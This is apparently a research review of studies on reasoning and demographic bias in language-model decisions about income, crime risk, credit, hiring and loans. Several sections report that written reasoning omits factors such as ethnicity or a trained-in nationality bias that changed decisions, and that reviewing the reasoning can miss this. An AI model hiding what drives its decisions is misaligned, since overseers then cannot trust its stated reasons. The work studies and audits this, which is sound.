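The ratio of created to resolved flips is weaker evidence that reasoning increases bias than it appears, because reasoning can resolve only flips that already exist, and there were few of those. Without reasoning, Qwen3 on Adult had 107 flips and 4,893 pairs in which both versions got the same answer. Reasoning resolved 75 of the flips (70%) and created 362 new ones by splitting 7% of the matching pairs.

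Pan and colleagues calculated what would happen if reasoning changed answers at random, treating the two versions of a case as unrelated. For Qwen3 on Adult, the chance that reasoning turns a no into a yes is about 0.077, and the chance that it turns a yes into a no is about 0.104. Both are almost the same for men and women.

A pair that starts with two noes becomes a flip if exactly one of them changes, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a pair that starts with two yeses, the probability is 2*q*(1 − *q*). There were 3,720 pairs with two noes and 1,173 with two yeses:

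expected created flips = 3,720 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,173 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) ≈ 744

An existing flip disappears if the no becomes a yes and the yes stays, or if the yes becomes a no and the no stays:

expected resolved flips = 107 × [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] ≈ 18

| | Expected if changes were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Created flips | 744 | 362 |
| Resolved flips | 18 | 75 |
| Ratio | 41 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |

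Random changes unrelated to sex would therefore have produced an even more lopsided ratio in all nine combinations. The researchers describe the imbalance as a structural consequence of starting with so few flips. The imbalance is evidence that reasoning changes many answers, but it would look much the same if the model ignored sex.

The answers for the two versions also usually changed together, as expected for nearly identical descriptions. The formula assumes independent answers, which might be reasonable for two people with unrelated records but is an extreme case for descriptions that differ by a word or two. It is therefore a poor benchmark for a harmless edit.

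### Discrimination or sensitivity to any edit

A better benchmark would come from a placebo swap, such as replacing "This person" with "This individual" in every description. Pan and colleagues report no such test. They argue that run-to-run noise cannot explain the created flips, because they set the models to choose the most probable word at every step, which should make the output repeatable. This rules out random sampling, but not sensitivity to wording. Changing one word in the prompt can change an early word in the reasoning, which affects everything after it. An irrelevant edit might therefore create as many flips as a change from "male" to "female".

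The direction of the flips is more helpful, since random sensitivity should favour neither group. Across all nine combinations, only the first group (men or White defendants) got a yes in 1,638 created flips, and only the second group (women or non-White defendants) did in 1,870. These totals are harder to interpret than the separate results, because a yes means a high income in Adult but a predicted crime or default in the other two datasets.

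| Model | Adult: yes for the man only / the woman only | COMPAS: yes for the White version only / the non-White version only | Credit: yes for the man only / the woman only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 186 / 176 | 170 / 174 | 61 / 44 |
| QwQ | 231 / 212 | 82 / 269 | 232 / 363 |
| R1-Distill | 337 / 309 | 63 / 116 | 276 / 207 |

On Adult, the created flips split almost evenly between the two directions for all three models. On COMPAS, QwQ predicted in 269 of its 351 created flips that only the non-White version of the defendant would reoffend. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 100, far larger than chance would produce. R1-Distill's flips lean the same way, with a statistic of about 16. On Credit, QwQ's flips lean against women and R1-Distill's against men.

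If a high income counts as the favourable answer, 1,927 created flips favour the man or the White defendant and 1,581 favour the woman or the non-White defendant. QwQ accounts for almost all of the difference. The evidence for a systematic racial effect is therefore strong for QwQ on one task, weaker for a second model, and absent for Qwen3. QwQ's result could partly reflect the unusual label "Non-White". Repeating the test with "Black" or with names would show whether it does.

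Switching reasoning off causes another problem. Without reasoning, QwQ answered no to both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 COMPAS pairs, and R1-Distill did the same for 4,971 of 4,995 Credit pairs. Answers this uniform leave almost no room for flips, so nearly any model that gives different people different answers will look worse by comparison. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reasoning can build up social bias, but that switching it off entirely made models perform worse.

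Qwen3 provides the fairest comparison, because it gave a real mix of answers even without reasoning. With reasoning, its flip rate rose on all three datasets, but by only 1.6 to 5.8 points. Reasoning probably makes answers more sensitive to a changed label, though by less than the results for the other two models suggest.

These datasets also record each person's actual outcome, so researchers could check whether the answers became more accurate and whether errors fell equally on both groups. Pan and colleagues leave such measures, including equalised odds, to later work. Accuracy matters especially for Adult, because sex helps to predict income. Men earn more on average, even though sex has no bearing on whether someone can do most jobs. A flip on the income question therefore shows that the label affected the answer, but both predictions may still be reasonable.

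### Conflicting results from stereotype questions

Most earlier research on reasoning and bias used stereotype questions like those in BBQ. Testers usually measure how often the model abstains when the passage doesn't give enough information to answer, and a higher rate is better.

In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One question mentioned a Mormon man and a Hindu man and asked which had more than one wife. Prompted to think step by step, one model wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. On average, the prompt reduced abstentions by 8.8 percentage points, but the results varied widely. Abstentions fell by about 18 points for text-davinci-002 and rose by about 2 for its successor, text-davinci-003. These models predate today's reasoning models, so the result is mostly of historical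 interest.

Shaikh and colleagues used two prompt layouts. On the CrowS-Pairs questions, the oldest model abstained 21% of the time with one layout and 52% with the other. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 24% and 23%. Reasoning therefore looked slightly helpful in the first layout and very harmful in the second, although the model's abstention rates with reasoning were almost the same.

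Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. On BBQ's ambiguous questions about age, a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.5% correctly, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. But these are two different models, and when the researchers instead prompted ordinary models to think step by step, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell in seven of nine comparisons. Those comparisons didn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the step-by-step prompt also listed the answer options and dropped an instruction to say when the passage lacked the answer.

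The same researchers trained ordinary models on examples of reasoning about unrelated reading passages. This raised Llama's accuracy on the ambiguous age questions to 75.8%, while training on the answers alone raised it to 71.3%. Across the nine comparisons, the answers alone produced between 70% and 92% of the improvement. The training passages included questions with no answer, so the models may mainly have learned when to abstain. On age questions that the passage did answer, the reasoning examples raised Llama's accuracy from 77.8% to 93.3%, while the answers alone lowered it to 63.8%.

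Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, also compared reasoning models with separate ordinary ones on BBQ, and concluded that reasoning often amplifies stereotypes. Their results don't clearly support this. They scored bias only among answers other than "unknown", and defined a higher score as fewer stereotyped answers. But their finding that bias was similar or worse in 9 of 11 categories holds only if a higher score is worse. With reasoning, the overall score fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for the Llama pair and rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for the Qwen pair, so one pair improved and the other got worse whichever way the score is read.

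Leaving out abstentions also hides an improvement. The ordinary Llama model failed to abstain on 18% of ambiguous questions, and the reasoning version on 10%. Stereotyped answers fell from about 10% of all ambiguous questions to 5% if a higher score means more stereotyping, or from about 8% to 5% if it means less. The BBQ score that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used for decision models avoids this problem because it includes, as a multiplier, the share of questions on which the model failed to abstain.

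Wu and colleagues found that reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more stereotyped steps. In one example, the model noted that a passage did not show who had planted a bomb, then brought up terrorism and chose the Muslim. When the researchers deleted the steps that another model had rated as biased and gave the remaining text to an ordinary model, that model's accuracy improved. This is good evidence that stereotyped text can cause a wrong answer once it is in the reasoning, but the deletions may also have removed the only steps that supported the wrong answer.

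Wrong answers came with longer reasoning in that study and in the study by Kabra and colleagues, where the reasoning averaged 244 tokens (words or parts of words) for wrong answers and 140 for correct ones. However, *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* found that length predicted bias poorly. Harder questions could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing the effect of length itself requires a control in which the model receives or writes equally long text without deliberating.

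Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested each model with and without a step-by-step prompt on four sets of questions about gender. With the prompt, abstentions on BBQ rose from 43% to 76% for Llama3-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. Results for Alibaba's models were mixed, and the size of the changes is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. Qwen2.5-7B's abstentions on BBQ fell by about 1 point in the main results but by 40 in the appendix. The researchers also limited the reasoning to 200 tokens, which probably cut off much of what QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, would have written.

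They suspect the improvements come from the models' familiarity with well-known benchmarks, since abstentions were highest on BBQ. But Llama and Mistral also abstained more often with reasoning on SocioEconomicQA, the newest of the four sets and the one they consider least likely to be in the training data. Llama's rate rose from 22% to 31%, and Mistral's from 65% to 79%. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the improvement on BBQ, but probably not all of it.

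### Word associations

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test modelled on the psychological tests that measure people's automatic associations. In the version about careers, the model receives a shuffled list of words about work and family and must write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" beside each one. The score is:

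bias score = share of work words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, −1 means that every choice goes against it, and 0 means that there is no overall lean. The researchers ran each of 15 such tests, covering race, gender, religion and health, 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
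|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most convincing of the large reductions because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in a single model, while the OpenAI comparison involves two different models. There was no significant change in Gemini, which also has a reasoning setting, or in Llama, which the researchers prompted to reason.

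Reasoning had no significant effect on associations without social content, such as the tendency to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning lets some models apply the values they learned in training, rather than that it weakens associations in general. They also caution that these models may simply score better on this task. Sorting a list of work and family words between a man and a woman is easy to recognise as a test of stereotypes, but a real application gives fewer clues.

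### Why the results differ

| Study | How reasoning varied | Task | Measure | Result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Prompt, same model | Stereotype questions | Abstentions | Worse on average, slightly better for the newest model |
| Kabra and colleagues | Different models | BBQ | Correct answers | Better |
| Kabra and colleagues | Prompt, same model | Ambiguous BBQ questions | Correct answers | Worse in 7 of 9 comparisons |
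| Wu and colleagues | Different models | BBQ | Stereotyping when the model does not abstain | No consistent change |
| Pearman and colleagues | Prompt, same model | Stereotype questions about gender | Abstentions | Better for two models on most sets, mixed for the rest |
| Apsel and Jones | Setting, prompt or different models | Word associations | Overall lean towards stereotypes | Much better for two of four model families |
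| Pan and colleagues | Empty reasoning, same model | Yes-or-no predictions | Flips | More flips in all nine combinations |

The last two rows appear to conflict most sharply, but mostly because the researchers measured different things. In the association test, choices for and against a stereotype cancel out, as opposite flips do in a rate gap. Pan's group found no consistent change in rate gaps either. Reasoning could reduce a model's general tendency to stereotype and still make its answers about individual people less stable.

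The tasks also reward different behaviour. On an ambiguous stereotype question, a model can avoid bias by answering that the passage doesn't say, and reasoning can help it reach that answer. The predictions about income, crime and credit required a yes or a no. A model that has learned to abstain when a question mentions religion may still not treat two loan applicants alike. Wording can matter even within hiring tasks. Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning removed a gap in interview decisions, but not after they told the model to be selective.

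Differences in task cannot fully explain the differences in results. A step-by-step prompt greatly increased abstentions on BBQ for Llama3-8B in one study, and slightly reduced correct answers for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B in another. The questions covered different groups, but the prompts also differed, and Shaikh's results show that the layout alone can reverse the apparent effect. A claim that reasoning reduces or increases bias therefore applies only to a particular model, task and prompt. The paired predictions are the most relevant evidence in the six studies for decisions about individuals, and they mainly show instability.

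### Equalising the reasoning as the model writes it

If small differences in wording grow as a model reasons, one remedy is to limit them at every word. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two copies of the prompt, one complete and one with words such as "woman" or "Muslim" replaced by a neutral marker. Before choosing each new word, they blend the scores that the two copies give it:

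blended score = (1 − *λ*) × score from the full prompt + *λ* × score from the masked prompt

With *λ* = 0, the group words have their normal influence, and with *λ* = 1, the scores come entirely from the masked prompt. The researchers set *λ* to about 0.6. They then exclude words that are too improbable under either the blended scores or the masked prompt, pick one of the remaining words, and add it to both copies.

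For LLaMA-2-13B, the method reduced the rate gap on a hiring dataset from 18.4 to 11.8 points and lowered a measure of bias on COMPAS from 0.161 to 0.119. Accuracy on general reasoning tasks barely changed, and the model ran about 10% slower. The models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common.

COFT's statistical guarantee applies only to single words. At the setting the researchers chose, the permitted words will include the actual next word in a comparable text at least 90% of the time. This does not limit how often two versions of an application get different decisions. The guarantee also does not extend easily to a chain of reasoning. The simplest way to combine the guarantees is to add up the 10% risks, and the total reaches 100% after ten words.

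The masking also covers only the words that someone has marked as sensitive, so a women's college or an address can still reveal the applicant's group. Because both copies receive every new word, a "she" in the reasoning puts the applicant's gender back into the masked copy. Removing the name and pronouns before the model reads the application would prevent that leak and need only one copy.

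## Whether the written reasoning reveals unequal treatment

An employer could check a model's rejections for bias by looking for references to race or gender in its written reasoning. This works only if the reasoning includes whatever changed the decision. Researchers have therefore looked for factors that change decisions but do not appear among the stated reasons.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. After seeing solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, models chose A more often on new questions, but they defended the answer on its merits without mentioning the pattern. On questions about social groups, they justified stereotyped answers without citing the stereotype. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring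 from anonymised résumés, cites this result as a reason to test each prompt with and without a short explanation.

### Hiring with realistic job details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for unmentioned factors in a more natural setting than the artificial option-A pattern. They took about 110 real résumés from IT workers, added names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

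With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were about 2 points or less. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, but some combinations of model, job details and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates.

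The added details also made the models more selective, which may explain part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95% with the simple prompt, so its acceptance rates could not differ much between groups.

Deleting a passage about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which also found that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, suggests another explanation. Alignment, the training meant to make models behave as their developers want, shifted the models' internal representations of these groups in the same directions.

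When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models for brief reasoning before the decision, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For this second test, they replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the stricter instruction.

The researchers then checked the reasoning in the conditions that produced significant gaps. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. This is not very surprising, because they had told the model to ignore race and gender and then asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning.

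A second check used Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning, which is much longer. The researchers told it that more than 200 people had applied and 20 could have an interview, and it accepted 39% of candidates. Its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them. If it acknowledged them in 5% of such cases, the chance of finding no examples among 63 would be about 4%, so the true rate is probably below 5%.

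One of these résumés described an electrical engineer with a military background and about 20 years of IT experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the reasoning treated the government experience as transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, the reasoning gave the format and the government experience as grounds for rejection. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own.

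### Editing the model's internal activations

Researchers can also look for the influence of race inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks gave four open models artificial decision problems written by Tamkin and colleagues, then averaged the activations separately for problems about Black people and problems about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which the activations separate the groups. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

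They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

edited activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the groups average 3 and 1, the edit moves every activation to position 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers made this edit at every word and in every layer.

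The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but the edit moves both groups to a midpoint, which would normally raise one group's rate and lower the other's. The overall rise of 13.5 points suggests that the edit changed something else as well.

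In another test, the models had to infer race. The researchers removed the names and added a line to each résumé listing membership in a university's alumni technology network. They matched two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. The edit shrank this gap too, although the researchers had derived the edit from data that contained no such college affiliations.

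This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and represented it much as they represent race signalled by a name. The evidence is not conclusive, because names also convey social class, which the direction may partly capture. Employers therefore cannot reliably hide a candidate's race by deleting names.

Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, but the reasoning they checked came from commercial ones, so they did not show that any one model both represented race internally and left it out of its written reasoning. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs of demographic information in the later layers of models that were reasoning. They caution that they tested few models and had many ways to choose what to report.

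### Searching for unmentioned factors automatically

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors, using a procedure with five steps:

1. **Propose factors.** The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and shows three from each to OpenAI's o3. That model suggests factors that might influence a decision, such as gender or tone, and ways to add or remove each one. It does not see any decisions.
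2. **Write the pairs.** GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. GPT-5.2 checks a sample for other relevant differences.
3. **Drop factors that the model openly cites.** The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the program drops that factor.
4. **Test the rest.** The model decides on both versions of 200 applications, then on more in stages. McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean in one direction.
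5. **Check the reasoning on flips.** GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning for the flipped pairs. If it finds the factor cited as a reason in more than 30% of them, the program drops the factor. What remains is a list of unmentioned factors.

The check in step 2 removed 235 of 556 proposed factors. It removed school prestige, for example, because the program compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. Age and seniority failed for similar reasons, so the procedure leaves many factors that could matter in hiring untested.

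To limit false positives, Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors. With 100 factors, each would need a p-value below 0.0005. They also set stricter thresholds at the early stages, because every extra look at the data is another chance for a false positive.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found 52 factors that appeared to affect decisions but were not mentioned in the written reasoning. Some of these overlap, since changing a pronoun and changing a first name count as separate tests of gender. The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, with an average of 3.4. Most of the demographic gaps favoured women or minorities. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, but they treat the two versions of an application as unrelated. McNemar's test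 accounts for the pairing and is more sensitive.

The procedure is conservative, so it can miss real effects. In five runs on loan decisions with one model, it found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice, though no two runs gave opposite results.

### Loans and differences between models

In the loan test, the researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. When the decision changed with the applicant's religion, the model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical figures but different decisions, the model treated the applicant's debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

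Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model, with a gap of 6 points in favour of minorities. One applicant, Andre Thompson, was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, the model rejected him, citing "potential fraud" and a mismatch between his income and his job in its written reasoning. When he was described as African American, it approved the loan, citing the same figure as a "strong income level".

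Models differ greatly in how often they mention demographic traits in their reasoning. In admissions, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cited perceived minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok wrote that one applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name, and that this "adds diversity value". GPT-4.1 favoured perceived minorities by 2.6 points but rarely mentioned minority status.

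The procedure found no unmentioned factors for Grok in admissions, but this does not mean that Grok treated applicants equally. Step 3 had already dropped 69 of the 79 proposed factors because Grok cited them often, so the researchers never tested whether those factors changed its decisions.

Training a model to reason did not clearly make it more open about what influenced its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is built on the same base but was not trained to reason. In the loan test, 99 factors significantly changed QwQ's decisions, and its reasoning cited 96 of them often enough for the program to drop them. For Qwen2.5, 107 factors changed decisions and the program dropped 104 for the same reason. The exceptions concerned ethnicity, gender and the formality of the writing. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal most of the factors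 that influenced these models, but not those that matter most to an audit for discrimination.

Reasoning models did better in an earlier experiment by Chua and Evans. These models acknowledged planted hints, such as a professor's opinion of the right answer, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for ordinary models. However, such hints are easier to recognise as an influence than an applicant's gender.

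### Training a known bias into a model

The studies described so far infer bias from the models' decisions, so they can't be certain of it. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary experiment, avoids this uncertainty because the researchers created the bias themselves. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, for approving every Canadian loan applicant and rejecting every American one. They also rewarded it for using the right format, but not for what it wrote in its reasoning.

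After training, about 99.5% of its decisions on 2,000 new applications followed this rule. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually in a summary of the application.

The bias showed up in how the model weighed other facts. One applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model's reasoning described the shortfall as "a minor concern" when he was Canadian, but cited "financial strain" and a high risk of default when he was American.

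The researchers then tested whether the decision depended on the reasoning or directly on the nationality in the application. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning and had the model decide again. If the model relied only on the application, nearly all the decisions should have flipped. About 85% stayed the same, so most of the effect of nationality came through reasoning that never mentioned it. When the researchers let the model add to the reasoning before deciding, 75% stayed the same.

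A commenter on the study argued that the model may choose its answer before it starts writing, write a justification for it, and then take its final answer from that justification. One of the researchers agreed that the results fit this description. The experiment shows that the final decision depends on the written reasoning, but not that the model first reached the decision through that reasoning.

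The researchers also trained models to base decisions on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. In the gender test, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to 98%, but the responses still seldom gave it as a reason for the decision. The net income results are more troubling for anyone who relies on a model to check reasoning. In that test, the researchers rewarded approval only when expenses exceeded income, the reverse of normal lending. The judging model correctly reported that the reasoning cited net income, but it did not detect that the reasoning described a $90 surplus as too small to support a loan and a $940 deficit as insignificant.

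### Measuring bias and differences in the text

These examples suggest two ways to examine reasoning on a larger scale. One is to label each passage as biased or unbiased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* for five small open models answering the BBQ stereotype questions. They used Llama 3 70B to label the reasoning and counted every wrong answer as biased.

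The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 in every category. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. If a fifth of answers and a fifth of reasoning passages were biased, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that 60% of the biased answers came with biased reasoning. A reader looking for biased passages would miss the other 40%.

The true relationship may be stronger than this, because some wrong answers are not stereotyped decisions. A model can err by choosing against the stereotype or by abstaining when the passage contains the answer. Errors in Llama's labels would also tend to weaken the correlation. Pearman and colleagues' own labels usefully separate reasoning that generalises about a gender from reasoning that does not match the model's answer.

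Rajwal and colleagues also gave the models reasoning to read before answering. The models gave worse answers after reading biased reasoning and generally better ones after reading unbiased reasoning. Openly biased text is therefore a useful warning sign, but an answer can still be unfair without it.

The other approach is to compare the reasoning for two versions of a case. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 medical exam questions and changed only the patient's pronouns, to "he", "she" or "they". They also made versions that each left out one important clinical finding, which gave about 23,000 questions per pronoun set. GPT-4.1 answered them, and a separate program scored how similar in meaning its explanations were across pronouns, with 1 as the highest score.

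The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86 for each pair of pronoun sets, and the lowest 5% of scores were below about 0.73 to 0.75. The researchers found that explanations in pairs near that lower end often emphasised different risk factors or ranked possible diagnoses differently. They conclude that pronouns affect the reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison between repeated answers to an identical question. Two explanations given for the identical question might also have a similarity of about 0.85. Three of their four printed examples end in different answers, and in all three, one explanation relies on a clinical finding that the other lacks. In one, a patient with lung disease has calcified plaques, a classic sign of asbestos exposure. The explanation for the "they" version omits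 the plaques and attributes the disease to radiation therapy. The questions may therefore have differed in more than the pronoun.

### Why silence does not prove concealment

An explanation can leave out race because race did not affect the decision. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* found that for the recent models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, editing the demographic details in CVs changed shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs, or less. If a shortlist changed only because of random variation between runs, the explanation has no demographic reason to include.

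The same problem affects Arcuschin and colleagues' results, because they sampled each answer with some randomness and collected only one answer per version. Their published figures make it possible to estimate how many flips the factor has to explain. For ethnicity in loans, the 6-point gap over 1,490 pairs means that about 89 more flips favoured the minority applicant than the majority applicant. The p-value corresponds to a McNemar statistic of about 53, so the total number of flips is:

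*b* + *c* = (*b* − *c*)² / χ² ≈ 89² / 53 ≈ 150

About 120 flips therefore favoured the minority applicant and 30 favoured the majority applicant. If those 30 were noise, about 30 of the 120 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips, or 60% of the total, to be explained by ethnicity. A completely open model would cite ethnicity in about 60% of the flipped pairs, but the actual figure was 1.7%.

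| Factor, task and model | Rate gap | Estimated flips | Share of flips the factor must explain | Flips where the reasoning cites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points | 150 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Spanish skills, hiring, QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 89 | 53% | 11.8% |
| Formal tone, loans, Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 129 | 51% | 2.4% |
| English proficiency, loans, Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 220 | 35% | 1.0% |
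| Gender, admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 208 | 27% | 10.9% |

In all five cases, the reasoning mentions the factor much less often than it would if the model were open about its reasons. The evidence is very strong for ethnicity in loans but weaker for gender in admissions, where Gemini may have acknowledged gender in up to two-fifths of the flips that gender explains.

The religion result is harder to assess because the published confidence interval is too wide for the stated 2,500 pairs and fits about 1,500 better. Religion would have to explain about 26% of the flips with 2,500 pairs, or about 44% with 1,500. In either case, the 12.4% citation rate means that the reasoning omitted religion in at least half of the flips that religion would have to explain.

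These estimates also show that the 30% threshold can be too high. If Gemini had cited gender in every decision that gender changed, the citation rate would have been about 27%, and the procedure would still have listed gender as unmentioned. A better threshold would depend on the share of flips that the factor has to explain.

The exact cutoff affects few results. The researchers measured citation rates on flipped pairs for 1,042 combinations of factor and model. The rate was 10% or less for 27% of combinations, above 50% for 55%, and between 20% and 40% for only 8%.

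Mistakes by the judging model are also unlikely to explain why the written reasoning does not reveal the unequal treatment. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 84. Its published scores imply that it missed about 3 of the 36 responses that cited a factor and wrongly reported a citation in about 13 of the other 64. It therefore tends to overstate how often reasoning cites a factor. It made the same error when the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour a group. The procedure caught 34 of 40 such cases and missed the other six because the judge reported citations that were not there.

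Arcuschin and colleagues don't make clear whether dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it. Their formal definition includes such remarks. But when they discuss Grok, which often mentions an applicant's background and calls it irrelevant to the loan, they treat counting these remarks as an error. A reader might be reassured by a dismissal, although the factor could still have influenced the decision.

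A model may leave an influence out of its written reasoning without trying to deceive, even when the omission is well established. Models can hide an influence when told to, as the planted biases show, but the nationality experiment neither told the model to hide anything nor rewarded it for silence. Its researchers suggest that the model rarely or never cited nationality before training, so the rewards had no such reasoning to reinforce. Chat models may also have learned earlier that lenders should not cite nationality.

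### What a reader of the reasoning can detect

A reader of one explanation can catch factual mistakes, conclusions that do not follow, and openly stated bias, such as a stereotype or a remark that an applicant adds diversity. But the reader cannot tell whether the model would have judged the same facts differently for someone else. For example, Claude's suspicion about a janitor with a six-figure income is sensible, and it looks unfair only when compared with the approval of an identical application.

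Reading pairs of explanations can reveal this kind of inconsistency, but only if the reader knows how much explanations vary by chance. The tester should therefore submit each version several times. If most of the explanations for one group describe the income as suspicious and few for the other group do, the difference is evidence of bias.

Real applicants do not come in identical pairs, so a reviewer could collect all the applications with a similar feature, such as expenses slightly above income, and compare how the reasoning describes that feature for each group. The reasoning would not have to mention the group explicitly, but other differences between the applicants could affect the comparison.

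A reviewer would not need the reasoning to detect a bias as extreme as the one trained into the loan model. As the model's researchers point out, comparing approval rates for Canadians and Americans would easily expose the bias, if someone thought to check nationality.

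## Adding deliberation and information requests

Many proposed systems take extra steps before deciding, such as arguing both sides of a case or asking for a missing document. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test whether these steps widen the differences between demographic groups. They give a model the same cases under five sets of instructions and compare its decisions and scores for people with different names.

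### Five instructions, one call each

The benchmark's public set contains 48 invented cases, each 40 to 75 words long. None includes a pronoun, an age, a location or any other demographic clue.

| Cases | Yes-or-no decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 job applicants | Advance to an interview | Quality, from 0 to 100 |
| 12 loan applicants | Approve the loan | Interest-rate tier, from 1 (lowest rate) to 5 |
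| 12 emergency patients | Escalate for urgent evaluation | Urgency, from 1 to 5 |

Each case comes in six versions, with names such as Greg Walsh, Tamika Jackson and Jose Rodriguez that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Each group has five names. The prompt describes the task, gives one of five instructions, and then presents the name and profile.

| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
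| Direct answer | Decide directly |
| Length-matched control | Use only the profile and apply the criteria uniformly |
| Elicited reasoning | Reason step by step, then decide |
| Simulated panel | Play an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, have them deliberate, then reach a consensus |
| Information request | Decide now or first request one more piece of information, and give a provisional decision either way |

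The control is about as long as the reasoning instruction (107 characters against 101) but does not ask for reasoning, so prompt length could not explain a difference in results between the two conditions. However, the control also tells the model to treat cases uniformly, which might reduce bias by itself.

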